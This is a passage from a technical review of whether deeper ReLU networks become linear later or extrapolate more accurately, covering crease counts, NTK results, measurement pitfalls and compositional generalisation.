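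A low error on held-out data from the training range is therefore no evidence of good extrapolation. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably such data can distinguish two candidate targets. If the targets have a root-mean-square difference of ε within the training range, and we have n observations with noise level σ, no test based on those observations can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)) of picking the right one, where Φ is the normal distribution function. With 100 observations and an ε of a tenth of the noise level, this limit is 69%, however different the targets are outside the training range.

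### Measuring straightness

To measure how soon a network becomes linear, Xu and colleagues draw 5,000 random directions and find where the ray in each direction leaves the training region. Along each ray, they record the network's predictions at regular steps up to 10r beyond that point, where r is the size of the training region, and fit a straight line to them. The R² of the fit is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line explains. An R² of 1 means the predictions lie exactly on the line.

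R² can be high even when a function is not linear. The parabola x², for example, has an R² of 0.956 between x = r and x = 11r. If a network's slope increases by 50% halfway along the ray, R² is still just above 0.99. A network without biases has an R² of 1 on every ray from the origin where its output is not zero, because it is exactly linear along the whole ray. R² is undefined when the output is constant, and small deviations from linearity can make it low when the output is nearly constant. Comparing the slopes on successive stretches of the ray with each other and with the slope of the far-field function avoids most of these problems.

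The last crease on a ray gives the exact distance T beyond which the network is linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compute all creases on a line segment layer by layer. They find the points where the first layer's sums reach zero, split the segment there, and repeat this on each piece for the next layer. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, but the method often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

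Checking a finite number of points is less reliable because it can miss changes between them. In a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a stretch where the advice was "strong left" inside a zone of "weak left", which sampled points had missed. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (2021) locates the creases, where the network's slope changes, approximately with a binary search, then computes them exactly.

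Both methods work on finite segments, so there could be another crease further out. Comparing each unit's sum at the end of the segment with the rate at which that sum changes along the ray can rule this out. If no sum is moving towards zero, no unit will switch again.

T is also an imperfect measure of behaviour because a single barely noticeable crease, such as the earlier one at x = 1,000, can determine it. A better measure to report alongside T is the distance beyond which the slope stays within, say, 1% of its final value.

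### Measuring confidence and activity

Hein and colleagues recorded the factor by which an input had to be scaled for confidence to reach 99.9%. A curve of confidence against distance gives more information, because confidence can drop again at a decision boundary further out. However, in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 when one score leads the other by more than about 17, so leads of 20 and 2,000 both give a confidence of 1. Plotting the lead itself avoids this problem, and the final slope of that curve shows whether confidence will keep rising.

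In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compute the average squared length of each layer's weighted sums, leaving out the biases, for unfamiliar inputs and divide it by the same average for training inputs. A ratio below 1 means that less of the signal from unfamiliar inputs gets through. Along a ray, this ratio normally grows with the square of the distance t, so we need to divide it by t² to compare different distances. Large activations can cancel, as in the tent function, so the norms of hidden layers don't determine the size of the output. Counting the active units in each layer helps distinguish a layer that has switched off from one whose outputs cancel later.

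To measure how unfamiliar a dataset is, Kang and colleagues train a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. Their score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the right answer on the unfamiliar data. It ranges from 0.5 for indistinguishable datasets to 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. Inputs at 2R and at 1,000R could both score 1, so the score doesn't measure distance from the training data. The researchers also measure how far the network's predictions are from the best constant prediction, which in classification is the frequency of each class in the training data. This gap is more informative than confidence when classes are unbalanced, because a network that ignores its input should still be 90% confident if 90% of the training examples belong to one class.

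Confidence can also be used to detect OOD inputs, by rejecting any input whose confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives five ordinary test inputs confidences of 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and four OOD inputs 92%, 70%, 55% and 40%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ordinary input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input. The ordinary input has the higher confidence in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

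The false-positive rate at 95% is the share of OOD inputs that pass a threshold set so that at least 95% of ordinary inputs pass. With five ordinary inputs, all of them must pass, so the threshold is 60%. Two of the four OOD inputs also pass, so the false-positive rate is 50%. This rate can be high even when the AUROC is fairly high. For Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and noise images, the AUROC was 0.83, but 82% of the noise images passed.

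Both measures depend only on the order of the confidences, so squeezing all nine values into the range from 99.0% to 99.9% without changing their order would change neither result. Confidence on ordinary inputs affects them as much as confidence on OOD inputs. If a deeper network is more confident on ordinary test images, its AUROC can improve even if its confidence far from the training data stays the same.

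### A protocol for comparing depths

Xu and colleagues trained networks with one and three hidden layers, but they also varied the width, learning rate, batch size and initialisation, and plotted the resulting errors together. Isolating the effect of depth would require holding these other factors fixed, which is difficult because several of them change automatically with depth.

The first is size. For a fully connected network with two inputs and one output, we can keep either the width or the number of parameters fixed:

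| Hidden layers | Parameters at width 64 | Width at about 12,700 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 3,184 |
| 2 | 4,417 | 110 |
| 4 | 12,737 | 64 |

An experiment should compare networks of different depths twice, once at fixed width and once at a fixed parameter count. At fixed width, the parameter count can grow fiftyfold with depth, while fixing the parameter count makes deeper networks narrower. If depth has the same effect in both comparisons, neither width nor parameter count alone can explain it. All widths should exceed the number of inputs, because otherwise the width limit on closed decision regions applies.

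The networks should also reach the same training loss, not just train for the same number of steps. Otherwise the comparison might only show that one depth learns faster. This matters especially for classifiers, which can usually reduce their loss by scaling up all their scores, and this also makes them more confident far from the training data. If some depth can't reach the chosen loss, that is a result about training and belongs in a separate report.

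Experiments need several random seeds because some outer slopes depend on random starting values, like the weight c in the first section. Aguilar and colleagues used three seeds, Kang and colleagues used five, and Bonnasse-Gahot used ten. Using 20 seeds instead of 5 halves the uncertainty of an average. Testing more rays does not replace using more seeds, because even 5,000 rays through one network all depend on the same weights.

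Matching the initialisation means giving networks of different depths the same signal strength at the output, which using the same recipe at every depth may not do. A wide ReLU layer with n inputs and weights of variance v/n multiplies the mean square of the signal by about v/2, so v = 2 preserves the signal's strength at any depth. PyTorch uses v = ⅓ by default, which divides the signal by √6 per layer, or by about 3,200 over nine extra layers. Without matching, a deeper network would start out much flatter than a shallow one.

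Weight decay raises a similar problem, because the same setting penalises a given function differently at different depths. If a chain of L weights multiplies to a slope s, the smallest possible sum of their squares is L·s^(2/L). For a slope of 100, that is 200 with one hidden layer (L = 2) but only 40 with three (L = 4). For a slope of 0.01, it is 0.02 with one hidden layer and 0.4 with three. An experiment should therefore include runs without weight decay, to separate the effect of depth from that of the penalty, and keep all other regularisation the same.

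Centring the data puts the origin in the middle of the training region. Every ray from the origin then starts inside that region and leaves it, and distances in multiples of R are comparable in all directions. If all inputs lay between 5 and 10, a ray from the origin towards positive values would pass through the data, but one towards negative values would never meet them.

Finally, the experiment should separate rays in directions that the training data cover from rays in directions that they don't. Covered rays show how a network continues a trend it has learned, but its behaviour on uncovered rays depends mostly on initialisation and regularisation. Xu and colleagues created uncovered directions by fixing the first input at 0.1 in all training examples. A first-layer unit's weight w₁ on that input then acts like part of its bias b, because the data constrain only the sum 0.1·w₁ + b. The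 settings w₁ = 0, b = 0.5 and w₁ = 5, b = 0 both contribute 0.5 in training, but when the first input is 10, they contribute 0.5 and 50.

In high dimensions, almost all random directions are uncovered. With 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, the angle between a random direction and the closest training image, measured from the centre, is typically more than 80°. Testing covered directions therefore requires rays that pass through training images.

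## Does depth delay the point at which a network becomes linear?

Depth can delay the point at which a ReLU network becomes linear, but the delay is modest in a random network with well-scaled weights. Every ray eventually stays in a single linear region, so the delay depends on how far out the ray crosses its last boundary between regions. This distance can be calculated for random networks and for infinitely wide ones. For trained networks of ordinary width, the main experiment pooled its results across depths, so they don't show the effect of depth separately.

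### Many creases can sit close together

A deep network can have exponentially many linear regions, but this doesn't push the last crease outwards. Take the function

q(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, returns to 0 at x = 1 and is negative beyond. Applying it ten times in a row takes ten hidden layers of two units each and gives 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1. To the right of 1, the first application gives a negative number, the second turns that into 0, and the output stays at 0. The output is also 0 to the left of 0. So this network has 1,024 pieces packed into an interval of length 1 and is perfectly flat everywhere else.

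A deep network can also have a single crease very far from the origin. In a chain of ten units where every weight is ½ and only the last unit has a bias, of −1, the last unit outputs ReLU(x/1,024 − 1), which switches on at x = 1,024. One hidden layer can do the same with a single weight of 1/1,024, but the deep network needs only weights of ordinary size.

### The average number of creases along a line

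Such constructions need carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, study how many regions a ReLU network has on average when its weights and biases are random. Their theorem requires that

- no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional layers;
- the weights have a joint probability density, and so do the biases, even once all the weights are known;
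- the density of each bias, given everything else, never exceeds a constant C_bias;
- the average slope of each unit's weighted sum never exceeds a constant C_grad, with a matching limit on higher powers of the slope.

For N units and n inputs, with N at least n, the average number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is then at most (A·N)ⁿ/n!, where A depends only on C_bias and C_grad.

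For a line, the argument is short. A unit switches wherever its sum, leaving out its own bias b, crosses the level −b. If the sum moves up and down by a total of M along a segment, then the number of crossings, averaged over all possible values of b, is at most C_bias·M. On a segment of length d, M is at most C_grad·d on average. Adding up all the units gives

average number of regions ≤ 1 + C_bias·C_grad·N·d

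The number of layers does not appear in the bound. A unit that takes the output of the ten-layer network above as its input could switch 1,024 times as the network's input goes from 0 to 1, but only because that output has slopes of ±1,024, which would make C_grad at least that large. To switch many times, a unit needs either steep slopes or a bias that happens to match a small oscillation. Hanin and Rolnick argue that neither is likely with a proper initialisation, and that both seem hard to learn by gradient descent.

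Depth can still affect the bound through C_grad. If all layers have the same width and each layer's weights have variance equal to 2 divided by its number of inputs, C_grad depends on the ratio of depth to width. This ratio is 0.1 for 10 layers of 100 units and 10 for 100 layers of 10 units. The bound is therefore independent of depth only if the width is large compared with the depth.

For three hidden layers of 32 units each, Hanin and Rolnick predict about 96 regions along a line, one per unit. Arora and colleagues' construction gives up to 32³ = 32,768 regions for the same layers.

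Depth may affect the spread in the number of creases along a line more than the average number. With one hidden layer, a line normally crosses each unit's crease exactly once, so every network with 96 units has 96 creases on the line. In deeper networks the number varies from one random draw to the next, and Hanin and Rolnick believe, but have not proved, that depth mainly affects this variation.

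### Where the creases lie in a random network

The number of creases doesn't determine how far they are from the origin. Hanin and Rolnick point out that multiplying all biases by c moves every crease c times further out without changing their number. We can find this distance by following one hidden unit along a ray from the origin.

Suppose the layers are very wide, the weights preserve the strength of the signal (v = 2 in the notation used for initialisation), and all biases have the same spread. At distance t, the sum of a unit in layer ℓ is then approximately Gaussian, with a variance proportional to

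t² + ℓs²

where s is the standard deviation of a bias divided by that of a first-layer unit's slope along the ray. The t² part is the same in every layer because the weights preserve it, while each layer's biases add another s². Rice's formula, a standard result on how often a random curve crosses zero, gives the average number of switches per unit of distance:

√ℓ·s / (π(t² + ℓs²))

Over the whole line, this adds up to exactly 1 for every ℓ. So each unit contributes one crease on average, whatever its layer, which agrees with the prediction of 96. But the creases of later layers are more spread out. Half of layer ℓ's creases lie within √ℓ·s of the origin, and this distance is 3.2 times as large for the tenth layer as for the first.

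Arranging 960 units in ten layers of 96 instead of a single layer multiplies the average number of creases beyond any very large distance by about 2.2, so the last crease on a ray is typically a little more than twice as far out. These late creases also bend the function only slightly, because a unit whose sum is αt + β switches at t = −β/α, which is large only if the slope α is small compared with β.

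The delay is much longer if the signal shrinks from layer to layer. PyTorch's default initialisation divides the signal by √6 at each layer but leaves the biases in later layers at their usual size. The same calculation gives the following distances, as multiples of the first layer's distance. The last column assumes two inputs and layers of 64 units.

| Hidden layer | Half the creases lie within (signal preserved) | Half the creases lie within (PyTorch default) |
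|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 17 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 615 |

A scaling identity from Hanin and Rolnick explains the last column. Multiplying all weights by c has the same effect on the creases as dividing the biases in layer k by cᵏ. Reducing v from 2 to ⅓ multiplies the weights by c = 1/√6, which has the same effect on the creases as making the biases in the tenth layer 7,776 times larger.

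All the network's slopes are small, so these creases are not faint by comparison. But these are the creases before training. With these starting values, a ten-layer network is almost flat over its data, so training has to enlarge the weights to fit a target that varies. By the same identity, larger weights move the later layers' creases back towards the origin, although the calculation does not give their final positions.

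### What training does to the count

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem allows weights that depend on each other, so it also applies to a network partway through training from a random start. However, there is no general reason why C_grad and C_bias should stay small during training, so the paper tests this by experiment.

In one experiment, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of various shapes to classify MNIST digits for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images, averaging over ten training runs and five planes per run. The count started near N²/2 for a network of N units, as predicted, then fell slightly and recovered.

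Further experiments used tasks on which having many regions should help. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units learned MNIST with some labels replaced by random ones, which it had to memorise. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions stayed close to 96, the number of hidden units, and grew only slightly as the share of random labels increased. The same architecture also memorised random labels for random points in the plane. It started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions and gained more when it had more to memorise, until the task became too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights never raised the count by more than a small factor.

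This is good evidence that ordinary training does not produce exponentially many regions. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the creases can move a long way without changing the count. They could have moved very far in the MNIST networks, whose biases started with a standard deviation of only 0.001 (the default for the experiments). This made s about 0.02, so half of the first layer's creases lay within 0.02 of the origin. An MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 lies about 9 from the origin, and before training, the ray through such an image crossed an average of only 0.1 creases beyond the image. If the trained network bends between the images, the creases have moved hundreds of times further out, and we could not tell this from the count.

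### How an infinitely wide network straightens

A theorem by Xu and colleagues describes trained networks, but only with one hidden layer and in the NTK regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, its random initial weights have a certain scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps on the squared error. Each weight then moves so little that the creases stay where the initialisation put them. The trained network is

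f(x) = Σ cᵢ·K(x, xᵢ)

where K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs, and the coefficients cᵢ make f fit the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ).

By the theorem, the average slope of the network's output between the points tv and (t + h)v, where v is a vector of length 1, approaches a constant β as t grows. A distance t proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the slope within ε of β.

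The proof treats the bias as an extra input that always equals 1. At distance t, the extended input is (tv, 1), and the angle between it and the limiting direction (v, 0) is arctan(1/t). A unit will switch further out only if its crease separates these two directions. For randomly oriented creases, the share of such units is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. The rest of the proof shows that the slope change from these units shrinks at the same rate.

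The 1/t rate is only an upper bound. If we take the factor t out of the extended input, it becomes t·(v, 1/t), and the kernel scales in the same way. What remains is a smooth function of 1/t near zero, so each training example contributes

K = k₀t + k₁ + k₂/t + …

for some constants k₀, k₁, k₂. The slope of this is k₀ − k₂/t² + …, so the error in the slope normally shrinks as 1/t², and doubling the distance cuts it to about a quarter. The same step works for a kernel with biases in several hidden layers, because taking t out divides every bias by t, as it did in the derivation of the far-field function. At infinite width, the error in the slope therefore shrinks as 1/t² at any fixed depth, and extra layers only change the constants.

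Xu and colleagues emphasise that their theorem gives a rate at which a finite network becomes linear, not just the fact that it eventually does. The rate does not show that the network becomes linear close to its data, because the distance t is measured against the bias input of 1, not the range of the data. If all training inputs lie within 0.1 of the origin, then at the edge of the data 47% of the units still switch further out along the ray, almost as many as the 50% at the origin. If the inputs extend to 100, only 0.3% of the units switch beyond the edge, so along the ray the network is already almost linear inside the training region.

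### The straight-line test

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether trained networks become linear close to their training data. Xu and colleagues ran their R² test, which fits a straight line to a network's predictions along each ray, on more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. The targets were quadratic functions and sums of cosines, square roots, or absolute values, with one, two, or eight inputs. The networks had 64, 128, or 512 units per layer and, in the usual count, one or three hidden layers.

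The main text of the paper reports that R² was always above 0.99, but the appendix gives a weaker result, with more than 96% of the values above 0.99. The appendix doesn't separate the results for networks with one and three hidden layers, so the exceptions could be spread evenly or all come from the deeper networks. If half of the results came from the deeper networks, up to 8% of those could have fallen below 0.99 even if none of the others did. The experiment supports the claim that both depths usually extrapolate along nearly straight lines, but it can't show whether one becomes linear farther from the training data than the other.

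It is also unclear whether the trained networks had biases. The formula in the appendix has none, and a network without biases would almost certainly pass the test. But some values fell below 0.99, which suggests that the trained networks had biases and that the formula leaves them out.

R² can also be high when some creases lie outside the training region. In a one-input network with PyTorch's default initialisation, one of the two schemes in the experiment, the first layer's weights and biases have the same distribution. Each unit's bias is therefore larger in size than its weight half of the time, so half of the first layer's creases start outside the interval from −1 to 1, the larger of the two training ranges. The predictions can still look straight if the slope changes at these creases are small compared with the slope the network has learned. This makes R² a poor tool for detecting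 a delay, because depth could move the last crease a long way without changing the result.

### What the extension to any depth adds

Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to fully connected networks of any depth in the NTK regime and conclude that the output is linear along every ray outside the data. This looks like the missing result about depth, but their kernel has no biases, and without biases there is nothing to delay. The kernel scales with its input, so f(tv) = t·f(v) and

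f((t + h)v) − f(tv) = h·f(v)

for every positive t, inside the training region as well as outside, just as for any finite network without biases.

A ReLU network without biases is also limited in the data it can fit. To fit y = x², it would have to output 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, but these inputs lie on the same ray from the origin, so its output at 2 must be twice its output at 1. The kernel regression behind the theorem also fails here, because the matrix rows for these two inputs are proportional and the matrix therefore has no inverse.

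What the kernel formula adds is the slope, f(v), and depth does affect that. Suppose the only training example is the point (1, 0) with a target of 1. The kernel then gives the following slopes:

| Direction | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.11 |

The second hidden layer carries more of the learned trend into directions without data, but both networks are linear from the origin onwards.

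### Far from the data but close to the origin

All these results measure distance from the origin, which is the same as distance from the data only if the data surround the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) examines the opposite case, in which the training inputs move infinitely far away in one direction while the test input stays near the origin. The network again has one hidden layer and is infinitely wide. Kim finds that its output curves near the origin, even though the test input is infinitely far from the data.

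A single training input at x = −1,000 is enough to show why. Near the origin, the kernel makes the trained network almost exactly proportional to

1 − πx + 2x·arctan(x)

The slope of this function is close to −2π far to the left and close to 0 far to the right, and 98.6% of the change happens between x = −3 and x = 3. The function is almost linear for nearly 1,000 units from the training input towards the origin, and then it bends. It bends there because the random creases cluster around the origin, and training in the NTK regime does not move them to the data.

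Kim goes further and claims that the network becomes exactly quadratic near the origin, with all derivatives beyond the second equal to zero. But the formula above expands to 1 − πx + 2x² − ⅔x⁴ + …, so the fourth derivative isn't zero. At x = 1, the formula gives −0.57, while the quadratic part alone gives −0.14. The function does curve at the origin, but a parabola approximates it well only over a short distance.

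The same thing would happen if someone trained such a network on calendar years from 1990 to 2020 without centring them. Its predictions would continue backwards in an almost straight line for nearly two thousand years, then bend around the year 0. Only about 0.02% of the units would still have to switch after 2020, so the predictions would be almost straight both across the training years and beyond them. Subtracting 2005 from every date moves the bends into the middle of the data.

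More layers would not remove the bend at year 0. In a random network that preserves the signal, the median distance of creases from the origin is 3.2 times as large in the tenth layer as in the first. If that distance is one year in the first layer, it is about three years in the tenth, so half of the tenth layer's creases are still almost two thousand years from the data.

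## Do deeper networks extrapolate functions more accurately?

Deeper networks do not, in general, extrapolate more accurately. The training data don't determine a network's slopes far from them, so accuracy there depends on how well the slopes that training produces match those of the target function. Extra layers change these slopes. In very wide networks, where we can calculate the effect, extra layers make the slopes in different directions more alike, which makes predictions of linear functions worse when there are few training examples.

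### Many functions fit the same data

Aguilar and colleagues compared the functions x² and 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by less than 0.27 in between. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. They trained one network per function on noisy samples between 1 and 2, then tested both networks between 2 and 10. The average error was 85% of the average true value for x² and 100% for the exponential.

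The two functions equal 9 and 16 at x = 3, and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.2. A single measurement there would have distinguished them, but adding layers to the network does not provide one.

Their other pair of functions shows that the data can have almost no influence on the extrapolation even without noise. Between −π and π, sin x and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by at most 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 800. Aguilar and colleagues trained tanh networks on each function, and between π and 3π the networks made nearly the same predictions whichever function had produced the data. Measured against the sine, the error was 154.3% for networks trained on the polynomial and 155.9% for those trained on the sine.

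### One input and the smallest weights

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, works out exactly how networks with one input and one hidden layer extrapolate when their weights are as small as fitting the data allows. The networks can have any width, and a free linear term ax + b is added to their output. Among the networks that pass through every data point, Hanin selects those with the smallest sum of squared weights, not counting the biases or the linear term. Extremely weak weight decay would select roughly the same networks.

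When the linear term is not penalized, the smallest penalty for a function is the sum of the absolute changes in its slope. Hanin proves that the networks that fit the data with the smallest penalty do not change slope before the second data point or after the second-to-last. On each side, they therefore extend the line through the last two data points indefinitely. Several functions that differ between data points can tie for the smallest penalty, but they all extrapolate in the same way.

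For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), the best network has slope 1 to the left of x = 1 and slope 3 to the right, with a penalty of 2. The network f from the first section, with c = 0, has a penalty of 3 because it also bends at 0. With c = 5, the penalty is 8. Keeping the weights small therefore determines the value of c, which the data alone did not determine.

This doesn't make the extrapolation correct. If the target is x², the network's error at x = 10 is as large as f's, and at x = −10 it predicts −10 instead of 100. The outer slope is also sensitive to noise, because only two points determine it. If the last two inputs are 0.01 apart and each target has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the slope is about 14.

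Hanin also proves that if the target's slope never exceeds L, the network's doesn't either. The error at distance d from the nearest data point is therefore at most 2Ld. But a network that stayed constant beyond the data would have an error of at most Ld, so this bound gives no reason to prefer linear extrapolation.

The free linear term matters more than it might seem. Ordinary networks don't have one and must build any overall slope from ReLU units, which costs weight. Without the linear term, the straight-line continuation has a penalty of 4, while f with c = 0 still has a penalty of 3. So does

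h(x) = 2 − ReLU(2 − x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

which fits the same three points. No network of this kind fits them with a penalty below 3, so f and h tie for the best. But f has outer slopes of 0 and 3, while h has outer slopes of 1 and 2, and at x = 10 they predict 28 and 20. Even the exact rule "fit the data with the smallest weights" can therefore leave the outer slopes open.

The paper leaves open whether gradient descent finds Hanin's networks. Hanin does point to a related result that, under some assumptions, gradient descent with random noise added to the targets favours the same set of networks.

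### How layers make directions alike

A network with one input has only two outer slopes, but a network with more inputs has a slope for every direction, and most directions may contain no data. Its predictions in those directions depend on how similarly its hidden layers represent different directions.

Take a very wide ReLU network with random weights and no biases, and feed it two inputs separated by an angle with cosine c. The cosine of the angle between their outputs from the first hidden layer is

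κ(c) = (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)) / π

and each further layer applies κ again. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, use this map to study how networks handle new combinations of familiar parts.

The first step is easy to check for perpendicular inputs. A unit's weighted sums for the two inputs are then independent, and we can scale them to have variance 1. After ReLU, each has a mean of 1/√(2π) and a mean square of ½. The mean product of the two outputs is therefore 1/(2π), and dividing by the mean square gives a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.318. The outputs are no longer perpendicular because ReLU sets negative values to zero, so both have a positive mean.

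| Hidden layers | Cosine for perpendicular inputs | Angle | Cosine for opposite inputs | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | −1 | 180° |
| 1 | 0.318 | 71° | 0 | 90° |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60° | 0.318 | 71° |
| 3 | 0.605 | 53° | 0.494 | 60° |
| 10 | 0.872 | 29° | 0.855 | 31° |

The derivative of κ is 1 − arccos(c)/π, which is below 1 for every c below 1. Each layer therefore brings the cosine closer to 1, the only value a layer leaves unchanged. Researchers call this effect vanishing angles. The angle shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller, because a layer reduces a small angle θ by only about θ²/(3π). After a large number of layers k, the angle is about 3π/k radians, or roughly 5° after 100 layers.

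In an untrained network, the correlation between the outer slopes in two directions, over random draws of the weights, equals the cosine between those directions after the last hidden layer. For perpendicular directions, it is 0.32 with one hidden layer and 0.87 with ten. A deep random network therefore tends to either rise in every direction or fall in every direction, at similar rates. Biases don't change this, because they don't affect the outer slopes.

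### What remains after training

In the NTK regime, training barely changes the hidden features, so this clustering of directions carries over to the trained network. Xu and colleagues set out the standard recursion for the kernel. For inputs of length 1 and a network without biases, it is

K₀ = c and Kⱼ = Kⱼ₋₁·(1 − θⱼ₋₁/π) + cⱼ

where cⱼ is the cosine after j hidden layers and θⱼ is the corresponding angle. For two identical inputs, all the angles are 0 and K with k hidden layers is k + 1.

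For the single training example from the previous section, (1, 0) with a target of 1, the recursion gives these slopes:

| Direction | 1 layer | 2 layers | 10 layers | Limit of many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The limit follows because the angle θ between inputs shrinks toward zero with depth. After k layers, the factor 1 − θ/π is about 1 − 3/k, so the recursion adds about ¼ to the kernel per layer, compared with 1 for identical inputs. In a very deep network, the slope in every direction without data is therefore a quarter of the slope in the training direction, even in the opposite direction.

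Whether the deeper network is more accurate depends on the target function. The functions x₁, ReLU(x₁) and |x| (the distance from the origin) all fit the training example, but their slopes in the direction (−1, 0) are −1, 0 and 1. The network with ten hidden layers is more accurate than the network with one if the target is |x|, and less accurate if the target is x₁. If the target is ReLU(x₁), the network with one hidden layer is exactly right.

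Suppose the n training examples have length 1 and point in different directions. As depth grows, the slope in any new direction tends to the sum of the n targets divided by n + 3, which is close to the average target when n is large. A very deep network in this regime therefore has nearly the same slope in every new direction, including directions close to a training example.

### Linear targets

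An average slope is a poor guess for a linear function, because the function rises in one direction as fast as it falls in the opposite one. Xu and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that a network with one hidden layer can match a linear target β·x everywhere. The network must be infinitely wide and trained in the NTK regime, and for a target with d inputs, the training data must include d perpendicular vectors and their opposites.

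We can check this with the kernel for one hidden layer, which for inputs of length 1 is

K(c) = c(1 − arccos(c)/π) + κ(c)

Reversing one input changes c to −c and arccos(c) to π − arccos(c). The square roots cancel in the difference, which leaves

K(c) − K(−c) = 2c

Since the target changes sign when the input is reversed, two opposite training examples get coefficients of the same size and opposite signs. Each such pair contributes a multiple of 2c, which is linear in the input. The trained network is a sum of these contributions, so it is linear too. It must equal the target, because only one linear function fits d perpendicular examples.

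To test the lemma numerically, Xu and colleagues generated 100 training sets by randomly rotating the 2d examples and solved the kernel regression exactly. The test error was zero up to rounding.

The cancellation occurs only with one hidden layer. With two, K(c) − K(−c) is no longer a multiple of c. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ and the training examples are (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives. At 45°, midway between two examples, the recursion gives 80% of the true value for two hidden layers, 66% for three and 28% for ten. In this example, adding layers makes the extrapolation of a linear function worse, although every depth fits the four training examples exactly.

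Theorem 2, also by Xu and colleagues, requires a condition on the training distribution instead of carefully chosen examples. The distribution's support must contain a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. The network with one hidden layer then converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows.

The kernel in the theorem's proof has no biases, so the network is exactly linear along each ray from the origin, and one accurate example anywhere on a ray determines all predictions along it. Distance therefore matters less to the theorem than it might appear. The training data still have to fill the gaps between directions. Denser data do this for deeper networks too, although deeper networks need more data.

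### When directions are missing

Lippl and Stachenfeld study a task in which a network has to predict the sum of two hidden values, one for each of the two components in an input. The input is a list of zeros with a 1 marking the first component and another 1 marking the second, so the target is linear in the input. But the data can't cover all directions, because no input has a negative entry.

Suppose that the values are −1, 0 and 1 and that training includes only pairs with at least one 0. The network must then predict the sum for pairs such as (1, 1), whose components it has seen only in other pairs. These test inputs lie outside the convex hull of the training data but are no further from the origin.

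Two inputs that share one component have a cosine of ½, and two that share none have a cosine of 0. By symmetry, the training pairs (v, 0) and (0, v) both get the coefficient av for some number a. The prediction for (1, 0) is a(K(1) − K(½)), which must equal 1. The prediction for (1, 1) is 2a(K(½) − K(0)), while the true value is 2. The network therefore predicts the fraction

m = (K(½) − K(0)) / (K(1) − K(½))

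of the true sum. The table shows m next to the results for x₁ + x₂ at 45°:

| Hidden layers | Share of x₁ + x₂ predicted at 45° | Share of the sum predicted for a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 59% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 66% | 30% |
| 10 | 28% | 9% |

A model without hidden layers is best in both columns because it can represent only linear functions. This restriction helps here, but it would prevent the model from fitting a nonlinear target.

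Lippl and Stachenfeld call the shortfall a memorization leak. The hidden features respond partly to single components and partly to specific pairs. Training spreads the weight over both kinds of response, and the weight on a specific pair does not help with a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in the limit of infinite depth, the features of a random ReLU network distinguish only complete combinations, so the network becomes a look-up table for its training examples.

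Larger training sets reduce the leak. If training includes every pair in which at least one component has one of three values that average zero, instead of only the value 0, the formula gives 81% for one hidden layer and 23% for ten. The value of m is the same whether the test values lie between the training values or beyond them.

In this theory, moderate depth can help when the target depends on combinations of components, but very large depth eventually prevents generalisation. In another task, a third component determines which of the other two matters, so the network has to use pairs of components. When there are three components, features for pairs in random ReLU networks grow stronger over the first few layers, then weaken as features for complete combinations become dominant. On the hardest version of the task, the kernel models classified either all or none of the new combinations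 correctly, depending on depth and activation function.

These effects also appeared in networks that can change their hidden features. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on pairs of photographs. For new pairs, the predicted sums were again roughly proportional to the true sums but too small. Larger training sets brought them closer to the true values, as the theory predicts. Moving the two digits further apart, which made the hidden features less specific to pairs, also improved the convolutional networks' predictions.

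The memorization leak therefore also occurs in networks of finite width. But these tests changed only the data and the image layout, so they don't show how much of the calculated effect of depth remains after ordinary training.

### Errors by target function

Xu and colleagues tested trained ReLU networks of ordinary width on several target functions. For the nonlinear targets, they trained on 20,000 examples and tested as far out as 10. In the cube-shaped training datasets, each input was between −0.5 and 0.5 or between −1 and 1.

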